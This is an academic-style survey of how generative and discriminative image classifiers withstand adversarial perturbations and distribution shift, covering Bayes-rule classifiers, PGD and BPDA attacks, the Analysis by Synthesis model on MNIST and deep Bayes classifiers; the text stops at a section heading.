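# Robustness of generative and discriminative classifiers to adversarial attacks and distribution shift

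## Two kinds of classifier and two kinds of robustness

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Machine learning has two broad kinds. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, directly from labelled examples. Most image-recognition networks work this way. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and uses it to infer the label. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate on inputs that differ from its training data. Inputs may differ because someone has altered them slightly to make the classifier err, which is an adversarial attack, or because the data have changed since training, which is called distribution shift. Since about 2018, researchers have been actively studying whether generative classifiers are more robust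 than discriminative ones to either.

The generative route rests on Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is the probability of class y before observing the input. The class-conditional likelihood p(x|y) is the probability density that the model assigns to x under class y. Summing p(x|y)p(y) over all classes gives p(x), the overall density of the input. Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier can pick the class with the largest p(x|y)p(y) without computing p(x).

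Dividing by p(x) keeps the ratio of the class densities but discards whether both are negligible, as a small example shows. Suppose each input is a single number, the two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 4. The log-odds for the second class (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the first) are x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2, which simplifies to 4x − 8, so the boundary lies at x = 2. At x = 1 the log-odds are −4, and the first class gets a probability of about 98%. At x = 40 they are 152, and the second class gets all but about 10⁻⁶⁶ of the probability. But 40 is 36 standard deviations from the nearer mean, where the density is about 10⁻²⁸² under the second class and 10⁻³⁴⁸ under the first, so in practice neither class ever produces such an input.

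Logistic regression, the standard linear discriminative classifier, would learn the same line 4x − 8 given unlimited data from these two classes, and its prediction at x = 40 would be just as confident. Unlike logistic regression, the generative classifier also provides the densities, which its user can inspect before trusting the label.

### Which kind needs less data

Statisticians compared the two routes long before anyone worried about attacks. In 1975 Bradley Efron studied the case in which each class really does follow a Gaussian, and found logistic regression one third to one half less efficient in its use of data than the generative method built on those Gaussians. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped the assumption that the generative model is true. They paired logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the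 features of an input as independent of one another within each class. Both compute the log-odds by adding one term per feature:

naive Bayes: log [p(y=1)/p(y=0)] + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ|y=1)/p(xᵢ|y=0)]

logistic regression: β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ

With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error that any linear classifier can reach. Naive Bayes also converges to a linear classifier, but its independence assumption determines which one, so its final error can at best match that of logistic regression. However, naive Bayes approaches its final error with far fewer examples. Ng and Jordan showed that it needs on the order of log n examples, where n is the number of features, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. Naive Bayes needs fewer because it estimates each feature's parameters separately. The chance that any one estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially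 with the number of examples, so a number logarithmic in n is enough to make all the estimates accurate at once. Accurate parameters give good predictions only if a fair share of the features carry information about the class, which the theorem has to assume. On 15 standard datasets, Ng and Jordan mostly saw the pattern they predicted, with naive Bayes ahead on small training sets and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it as the training sets grew.

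That is still the textbook advice, and *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats it. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and to the loss function that practitioners minimise. They also tested both classifiers on top of large pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes again converged faster in every setting, but the crossover between the two appeared only with networks pretrained on labelled data.

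Xue and Titterington (2008) do not accept the general lesson. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, they reran the 15 experiments and found a similar pattern for the original pair of classifiers on the continuous data. But when they let the Gaussians have correlated features, the generative classifier beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones. They conclude that the choice depends on how far one trusts the specification of p(x, y) compared with that of p(y|x). This seems the sounder reading, and it matters more for images than for 15 small tabular datasets, because nobody can write down the true density of photographs.

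### Adversarial perturbations

In all these comparisons the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution. Given an input x with true label y, the attacker looks for a nearby input x′ that the classifier gets wrong. The distance between x and x′ is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. The most common test setting uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and allows an L-infinity change of 8/255. That is about 3% of the brightness range, and hard for people to see. Yet changing every value by that amount gives an L2 distance of 1.7, and much of the trouble with high-dimensional inputs comes from small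 changes adding up in this way.

A threat model specifies the norm, its limit and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, so they must use the classifier's outputs or attack a substitute model, hoping that the inputs that fool it also fool the classifier.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x and repeats one step:

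xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

L is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. "Proj" moves the input back inside the limit if a step takes it outside. The formula is for the L-infinity norm, and other norms use a different step direction and projection. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines several attacks that need no manual tuning: versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses no gradients.

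Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Nobody can check every perturbation, so evaluators count the inputs on which all their attacks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. They report a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and 71.07% for one of the most robust networks they studied.

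Networks at that end of the range are robust because of adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss within the allowed distance of each input, using PGD to find that worst case. The method requires a lot of computation, and training against one norm gives only limited protection against others, but it is one of the few defences that have remained effective.

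*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains why many of the others failed. PGD needs a gradient that points towards an error. If a defence destroys that gradient, PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even though the defence hasn't removed any errors. This is called gradient masking. It can come from steps that have no usable derivative, from randomness at test time, or from computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on it, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

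Their main tool for the first problem is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence first cleans an image x with a function g and then classifies the result with a network f. If g is hard to differentiate, the attacker runs g as usual on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a simple differentiable function that behaves similarly. Since cleaning is meant to leave the image almost unchanged, the identity function often works, and the attacker then uses the gradient of f at g(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

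Both remedies matter especially for generative classifiers. Several of them estimate p(x|y) by random sampling or run an optimisation loop for every test image, which can unintentionally make gradients unreliable. Athalye and colleagues warn that something is wrong with an evaluation if a single gradient step does better than many, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can replace the image with another one.

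A defence that passes such checks must still be tested with an adaptive attack, one built with full knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that could be high even when the classifier was right. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack score for an unusual classifier is provisional.

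### Distribution shift

Under distribution shift, the test data differ from the training data, but no one searches for inputs that cause errors. Some test sets contain familiar images corrupted by noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Others come from a new domain, such as drawings instead of photographs, or tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The same kinds of input can also appear in different proportions than in training.

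Changed proportions can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the ground scores 95% on test data with the same proportions, but misclassifies every cow on sand. The ground is called a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but not after the shift. Average accuracy does not reveal the problem while the proportions stay the same. Researchers therefore split the test set into groups by class and background and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 0% in this example.

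When the shift comes from corruptions or new domains, models that do better on ordinary test data also tend to do better on shifted data, so a high score after the shift may only mean that the model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on the ordinary data would predict. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many existing models. If the curve predicts 60% and the model scores 66%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

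Bayes' rule shows how to correct for one kind of shift. If only the class proportions change and the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, replacing p(y) is enough. In the Gaussian example, if the second class becomes nine times as common as the first, its log-odds rise by log 9, about 2.2, and the boundary moves from 2 to about 1.45. Adding the same constant to the log-odds of a well-calibrated discriminative classifier also works, so this is hardly an argument for generative classifiers.

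### Why the generative route might help, and a first doubt

The main argument for a generative advantage starts from the off-manifold conjecture. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, a thin, curved region called the data manifold, and the conjecture is that adversarial inputs lie away from it. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) argue in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that the likelihood p(x|y) roughly measures how close x is to the manifold of class y. A slightly altered picture of a 7 is still much closer to the 7s than to the 1s, so its likelihood under "7" should remain the highest even if the likelihoods under all ten digits drop. If an attacker alters the image enough to change the predicted label, p(x) should be low enough to reveal the attack.

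Li and colleagues use this to build a simple detector, which rejects an input when −log p(x) exceeds the training average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. In the Gaussian example, the average is about 2 and the value at x = 40 is about 650. A purely discriminative classifier does not allow this check because it does not model p(x).

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class's probability until the network was more than 90% confident in that class. The resulting images still look like noise. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, against roughly 10 for real images of a class on the same measure. Because so much of the space is confidently labelled "cat", every picture of a dog is close to a "cat" region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the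 best had regions of around 250 dimensions and still confidently assigned noise to most classes. The link between region size and robustness is a correlation, backed by a toy calculation. It favours generative classifiers only if they use the density itself, because Bayes' rule alone produces the same misplaced confidence, as the x = 40 example shows.

Another argument for generative classifiers is that they must model every pixel, since each one contributes to p(x|y), whereas a discriminative classifier may rely only on whatever separates the classes, such as grass or a faint texture. This argument has some merit but is weaker than it seems, because the label need not depend on every part of the image that the model has learnt. If a part has the same distribution in every class, its contribution is the same for all of them and cancels when the classifier compares likelihoods.

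Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) cast early doubt on the conjecture in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres". They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million more. They then ran PGD with the projection changed to keep each point on its own sphere, and found errors. The nearest error to a typical point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

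These adversarial inputs are on the manifold. The data density is uniform on each sphere, so even a perfect model of p(x) would assign the adversarial point the same density as the original point, and the detector would accept it. "Adversarial Spheres" also proves that the geometry forces errors to be close to most points. For a classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error cannot exceed roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10.

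A generative classifier with the correct density for each class would be immune to this problem, because the outer sphere's density is zero everywhere on the inner one. Li and colleagues point out that earlier defences attached a separate density model to a discriminative classifier, and that such a model cannot detect errors specific to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues had already shown that such combinations were weak in practice. PixelDefend moves each image to a more probable one nearby (purification) before an ordinary network classifies it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which BPDA reduced to 9%. Against Defense-GAN, a similar method for handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images on the generative model's own manifold, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. A generative classifier avoids this mismatch by using one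 model for both density estimation and classification. But the theorem still applies, because it covers any classifier that makes some errors.

However, the theorem is only about spheres, and even there robustness is possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect classifier for the spheres that resists attack and needs only a modest amount of data. It relies on the distances between points, which are typically shorter on the inner sphere than on the outer. There was also plenty of room for a more robust classifier on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

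## Analysis by synthesis: one variational autoencoder per digit

The hypothetical errors that Gilmer and colleagues constructed for MNIST showed that a digit classifier could in principle be far more robust than ordinary networks. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tried to build such a classifier using generative models. Their classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has a separate model for each digit and assigns an image to the digit whose model reproduces it best. They would call MNIST solved only if a classifier reached 99% accuracy and the images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people.

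### The variational autoencoder

Each of the ten models is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that describes an image with a few hidden numbers. To generate an image, a VAE samples these numbers as a latent vector z from a standard normal distribution p(z). A neural network G, the decoder, turns z into an image G(z), and the VAE models a real image x as G(z) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every pixel. In ABS, z has 8 entries, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Without the noise, each decoder therefore produces images from a set that has at most eight dimensions, and this set is the model's approximation of the data manifold for that digit.

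The likelihood of an image is an average over all latent vectors, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Nobody can compute this integral exactly, and drawing z at random gives a poor estimate because almost every z decodes to something unlike x. A VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which proposes for each image a distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that could plausibly have produced it. Averaging over q instead of p(z), and correcting for the change, gives

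log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Its right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image accurately. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalises latent vectors that are improbable under p(z). Training adjusts both networks to raise the average ELBO on the training images.

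The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's proposal and the true distribution of z given x. If this gap is larger for the correct digit than for a wrong one, a classifier that compares ELBOs can choose the wrong digit even when the correct digit has the higher true likelihood.

### From ten autoencoders to a label

Schott and colleagues trained one VAE on the 0s, one on the 1s, and so on. The encoders are ordinary neural networks, which an adversarial perturbation could fool, so ABS uses them only in training. At test time it searches for the best latent vector directly. With the terms that are equal for all digits collected in a constant, the score of digit c is

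ℓ*_c(x) = max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant

The first part is the squared distance between the image and the decoder's output, and the second is a penalty for unusual latent vectors. The search tries 8,000 random latent vectors, keeps the best, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The random candidates are meant to keep the search from getting stuck in a poor local optimum. For all ten digits together, the search compares the image with 80,000 decoder outputs and takes 500 gradient steps.

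The digit with the highest score becomes the label. ABS then computes its confidence with a modified softmax:

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ*_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ*_c) + η)

The scale α is fitted to make the probabilities as accurate as possible. The offset η is meant to prevent the misplaced confidence seen at x = 40 in the Gaussian example. Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits is 90%. At that confidence, the winning digit's exponential is 80 times η if the exponentials for the other nine digits are negligible. If the winning exponential shrinks to η, the confidence drops to 18%, and if it shrinks much further, every digit gets about 10%.

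The offset never changes which digit scores highest, so it does not affect robust accuracy. It is meant to lower confidence on images that show no digit. To test this, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image until a classifier was at least 90% confident in a chosen digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both reached 90% on unrecognisable images, while ABS did not. Adding the same offset to ordinary networks did not help, presumably because their outputs do not all fall when an image is strange.

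A variant, Binary ABS, uses the same trained autoencoders but first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. This loses little information because MNIST images are almost black and white. Binary ABS also multiplies each digit's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06, chosen to improve accuracy on the training labels, which adds a small discriminative element.

### A guaranteed radius

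Because the score depends on distances, it can change only gradually as the image changes, and this leads to a guarantee for L2 perturbations. Let r be the distance from x to the drawing that the correct digit's decoder makes with its best latent vector z*. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest image that a wrong digit's decoder can draw at all. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance ε. By the triangle inequality, the correct drawing is now at most r + ε away, and every drawing by the wrong decoder is still at least d − ε away. In the worst case the wrong digit also pays no latent penalty. The label is therefore safe as long as

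(r + ε)² + σ²‖z*‖² < (d − ε)²

Solving for ε gives the guaranteed radius against that wrong digit:

ε = (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / 2(d + r)

The guarantee for the image is the smallest such value over the nine wrong digits. If the two latent penalties are equal, the last term disappears and the radius is half the gap between the two reconstruction distances. With d = 5 and r = 3, the radius is 1, since a move of that length can bring both distances to 4. The paper's closed formula has d where its inequalities lead to d², which looks like a misprint.

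Schott and colleagues report an average guaranteed radius on the MNIST test set of 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. The best comparable figure they knew of was 0.48, from a specially trained discriminative network. For L-infinity perturbations, the median guaranteed radius was only 0.06.

These guarantees depend on finding the true minimum for d. If the search misses the wrong decoder's closest drawing, both d and the radius will be too large. Schott and colleagues consider their estimates very tight because the latent space is small and smooth and they also sample it by brute force. The average changed by only about 0.005 across ten repetitions with different random seeds, which supports their view but does not prove that the search always finds the minimum. The derivation also assumes that the classifier always finds the best latent vector, but the actual classifier searches for only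 50 steps. Later certificates for diffusion-based classifiers do not depend on such a latent search.

### How it performed under attack

A guarantee gives a lower limit on robustness, while attacks give an upper limit. Schott and colleagues ran a large collection of attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The latent search made backpropagation through ABS hard, so they estimated its gradients numerically by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changed. They also transferred perturbations from other networks and used attacks that need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong. A new attack of this type, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks until the prediction changes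 and then restores as many pixels as it can.

They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the wrong digit with the highest score, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's drawing, and repeats this until the label changes. A binary search then shortens the perturbation.

The main competitor was the adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. At the time, it was the only defence that Athalye and colleagues considered effective. In the table, each percentage is the accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks at the given limit. The number in brackets is the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, which is the size at which accuracy falls to 50%.

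| Classifier | Unaltered images | L2 up to 1.5 | L-infinity up to 0.3 | L0 up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network on binarised images | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) | 34% (10) |
| Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |
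| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |

ABS is far ahead under L2 and much better than the adversarially trained network under L0, where changing four pixels typically fools that network. But under L-infinity ABS almost completely fails, with 8% against 88%. This is probably because the ABS score sums squared errors over the whole image. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by an L2 distance of 8.4, several times what ABS can usually withstand.

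Binarisation repairs this weakness, and the remaining gap between 77% and 88% depends on the chosen limit. Madry and colleagues trained their network for perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy drops steeply just beyond that, reaching 50% at 0.34. Binary ABS falls to 50% only at 0.44, so a limit of 0.35 would have put it clearly ahead. Schott and colleagues prefer the median because it doesn't require choosing a limit. Still, the network from Madry and colleagues is the better classifier if the attacker cannot exceed 0.3, the limit it was trained for.

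Binarisation itself accounts for much of the improvement. A change of less than 0.5 cannot flip a pixel that is fully black or fully white, so the attacker can use only the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. An ordinary network with binarised inputs already reaches 64% accuracy at 0.3 and has the same median as the network of Madry and colleagues. The generative model adds 13 percentage points. However, binarisation also cuts the L2 accuracy of ABS from 80% to 39%. Schott and colleagues describe their approach as the state of the art for all three norms, but this claim relies on two different classifiers.

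The nearest-neighbour classifier has no neural network and copies the label of the most similar training image, yet it beats the adversarially trained network under L2, by 53% to 35%. Like ABS, it compares distances between images, and the same triangle-inequality argument applies. Some of the robustness of ABS therefore probably comes from measuring distances in pixel space, which works well for small, centred digits on a black background. The autoencoders raise accuracy on unaltered images to 99% and add a good deal of robustness.

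The 80% may overstate the robustness of ABS, as earlier results did for the network of Madry and colleagues. That network kept between 88% and 96% accuracy under L2 attacks that follow its gradient, and its designers had reported a median perturbation above 5, but the Boundary Attack reduced the accuracy to 37% and the median to 1.4. For ABS, the Latent Descent attack, which was designed for it, left 85% accuracy, while two attacks that used no knowledge of the model's structure left 83%. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, an attack with full knowledge should do at least as well as attacks without it, so a better adaptive attack probably existed. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the missing gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage, and they promised to release the trained model for others to attack.

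### The inversion attack

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, developed an attack on classifiers that search for a latent vector. The attacker needs to know how the best latent vector z* changes with the image x, but z* is the end point of an optimisation and has no formula. Implicit differentiation would give this derivative, but it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives at every step of the attack. Backpropagating through the whole search also takes a lot of computation, and the gradient tends to vanish over hundreds of steps.

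They solve this by backtracking. The attack first finds z* with a standard optimiser, then takes five steps uphill, away from z*, and five steps back down. It backpropagates through only the last five steps. The step size is the largest that still returned to z* in a pilot run. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the result approximates the true derivative, because the derivative can be written as an infinite series and the five steps give roughly its first terms.

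Using this gradient, the attack minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the correct class still has the higher score. It runs from two starting points, the original image and an image that the generative model can produce exactly, and keeps the smaller perturbation. To save time, an extra encoder supplies a first guess for z*, which cuts the search from 350 steps to 200 for each update of the image.

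The derivative of z* should matter less for ABS than for other defences. ABS classifies with the same score that z* maximises, so a tiny shift in z* leaves that score unchanged to first order. If the search has converged, the gradient of a digit's score is just (G_c(z*) − x)/σ², which anyone can compute from the drawing. Subtracting one digit's gradient from another's cancels the image x, so the most efficient direction for an attacker runs from the correct digit's drawing to the wrong digit's drawing. Latent Descent instead moves the image straight towards the wrong drawing, so part of its perturbation goes into reproducing that drawing's blur. The derivative matters more for Defense-GAN because its classifier receives only G(z*), so the image affects the result only through z*.

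Chen and colleagues trained their own versions of ABS to tell 3s from 5s, and compared the inversion attack with an older BPDA attack based on Latent Descent. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so the distances here are halved to match those of Schott and colleagues. With 8 latent dimensions, the average successful perturbation had an L2 size of 2.4 under the inversion attack and 3.1 under the BPDA attack. With 32 dimensions, the sizes were 1.95 and 2.7. The inversion attack's perturbations were therefore 21% to 27% smaller. The inversion attack also lowered accuracy more at equal distortion when the task was to tell aeroplanes from horses in CIFAR-10, although those accuracy curves are based on 100 images.

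The 2.4 figure is close to the median of 2.3 that Schott and colleagues had already found by combining all their attacks, so "breaking" is too strong a word for what happened to ABS. The comparison is loose because 2.4 is an average for two digits, 2.3 is a median for ten, and the networks differ. But it gives no sign that the original evaluation was badly wrong, unlike the collapse of PixelDefend under BPDA. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that ABS remains about as robust as adversarial training.

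More importantly, Chen and colleagues found a reason for ABS's failures: models with more latent dimensions were easier to fool. In the drawings for their adversarial images, the autoencoder for 3s could not produce a convincing 5 with 8 dimensions, but could with 32. They call the latent vectors responsible "holes". These vectors decode to images outside the training distribution, or even to classes the model has never seen. A more flexible decoder brings the wrong digit's nearest drawing closer to the image, which reduces both d and the safe radius. A VAE can therefore become a less robust classifier as it becomes a better generative model.

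Chen and colleagues tried to close the holes by discouraging latent vectors that were rare among the training images, but robustness did not improve noticeably. In the Delft dissertation *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov argues the opposite, that holes enable a VAE to handle both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. That could be true of a detector that uses an input's position in the latent space, but the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that holes mostly harm a classifier that picks the best reconstruction.

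### Beyond digits

In a preliminary experiment, Schott and colleagues applied ABS to CIFAR-10 and got 54% accuracy on unaltered images, where ordinary networks reach about 95%. That is too low for the classifier to be of much use, however well it resists perturbations. According to *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024), other VAE-based classifiers, including the deep Bayes models of Li and colleagues, have reported accuracies below 50% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

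The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that ABS is computationally impractical for datasets with many classes, because it needs an autoencoder for every class and a separate gradient search in each one for every image. It also notes that binarisation, which provides the resistance to L-infinity attacks, can be used only on greyscale images.

Pixel distance is a deeper obstacle, because two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly all their pixels due to background, lighting and pose, whereas two pictures of a 7 differ in relatively few. A background that is equally common in every class cancels out when the classes are compared only if the densities are perfect. Ten imperfect autoencoders each make their own errors on the background, and these can easily outweigh the difference between a dog and a cat. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for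 Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, also identifies the measurement of image similarity as critical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and proposes a metric that significantly improved generative classifiers on these datasets.

The thesis also describes the problem that Chen and colleagues found, under the name "out-of-domain reconstructions". Generators that are too powerful can produce images from outside the training distribution. Photographs require a much more expressive decoder than digits do, but the more images a decoder can produce, the less information a successful reconstruction gives the classifier.

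An Ju and David Wagner made the most direct attempt to extend the method. Their E-ABS (2020) aims to give more reliable likelihoods for images outside a class, so that a wrong autoencoder no longer scores well by reproducing them. It was more robust than both ABS and adversarial training on photographs of house numbers and on traffic signs. These are real colour images, but the classes still differ by simple shapes in the middle of the picture, much as digits do. The thesis accordingly claims success for "structured colored images" and treats CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as a separate challenge. Its last part turns to a hybrid that draws on discriminative models, which do not have to model images. Schott later worked with Zimmermann and colleagues on a different type of generative classifier for photographs. Their paper (2021) opens by observing that the robustness seen on MNIST had not appeared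 on more complex datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with human judgements

Schott and colleagues also wanted the images that fool ABS to look ambiguous to people, and many do seem to lie between two digits. They showed this with example images but did not test it on other observers. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) ran a related test with human observers. A controversial stimulus is an image that two classifiers confidently place in different classes. At least one classifier must be wrong, and people's judgements show which. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, this method doesn't have to assume that a small change leaves the true label intact.

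The method creates such an image by starting from random noise and following the gradient of a score. For example, for classifiers A and B and digits 3 and 7, the score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability that the image contains a 3, A's probability that it does not contain a 7, B's probability that it contains a 7, and B's probability that it does not contain a 3. The score is high only if both classifiers are confident and disagree. Golan and colleagues did this for all pairs among nine MNIST classifiers. They showed 720 of these images, together with 100 ordinary test digits, to 30 people, who rated how likely each image was to contain each digit.

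When two discriminative classifiers disagreed, people usually could not recognise the image as a digit. When a discriminative classifier disagreed with ABS, people almost always recognised the digit that ABS had chosen. Across all 820 images, the outputs of ABS correlated best with the human ratings. Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for this result. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit as in ABS, did not match people better than a single network did. Features from a larger network trained on natural photographs did not match people better than ABS did, and ABS still matched them best when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

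Still, the average rating of the other participants predicted each person's answers significantly better than any classifier did. On the 100 ordinary digits, ABS predicted human ratings less well than the discriminative networks did, so its advantage came entirely from the strange images.

A Gaussian kernel density estimator, a much simpler generative classifier, came second. It places a small Gaussian around every training image of a class and adds them up. It has no neural network and, like the nearest-neighbour classifier, depends entirely on pixel distances. Golan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, leaving out ABS because it had not scaled to that dataset. A hybrid of generative and discriminative training matched people best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. The kernel density estimator came last, and people mostly could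 not recognise the objects it had detected.

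## Deep Bayes: comparing seven model structures under attack

ABS differed from its competitors in several ways, so its results could not show how much of the robustness came from modelling p(x|y). Li and colleagues came closer to isolating this effect by training seven classifiers with the same kind of latent vector, nearly the same networks and the same training objective. They varied only how the image x, the label y and the latent vector z depend on one another. Four of the classifiers are generative, which Li and colleagues call deep Bayes classifiers, and three are discriminative.

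### The seven structures

Each classifier models the joint distribution p(x, z, y) as a product of simpler ones:

GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)

GFY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)

GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

GBY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)

DFX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z, x)

DFZ: p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z, x)

DBX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z)

The first letter of each name stands for generative or discriminative, and the last letter gives the variable that comes first in the product. The middle letter is B for bottleneck models, in which the image and label are connected only through z, or F for fully connected models, which also link the two directly. GFZ, for example, draws z, then a label that depends on z, then an image that depends on both. ABS has the GFY structure.

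Training raises the ELBO, as for any VAE. To classify an image, the model estimates p(x, y) for each class c and divides by the total:

p(y_c|x) ≈ s_c / Σ_j s_j, where s_c = (1/K) Σ_k p(x, z_k, y_c) / q(z_k|x, y_c)

The encoder q takes the image and a candidate label and outputs a distribution over z, from which the classifier draws K = 10 latent vectors. As in the ELBO, dividing by q corrects for drawing z from the encoder, so s_c is an unbiased estimate of p(x, y_c). This technique, called importance sampling, needs only 100 latent vectors for ten digits, far fewer than the search in ABS. However, deep Bayes uses the encoder at test time, which Schott and colleagues had avoided because an attacker could fool it, and its answer depends on random draws.

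In DFX and DBX, p(x) is the same factor in every class's estimate. It cancels in the division, so these models never learn it, and their answers do not depend on whether the image is plausible. Bayes' rule also removes p(x) from the generative models' answers, but only after they have computed a separate density for each class. A class can score well only if the decoder can produce something like the image from latent vectors that suit that class. DFZ lies between these two groups because it learns a density through p(x|z) but uses a separate network, p(y|z, x), to predict the label directly from the image. The density cancels from its class probabilities, although a detector can still use it.

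### Accuracy under white-box attack

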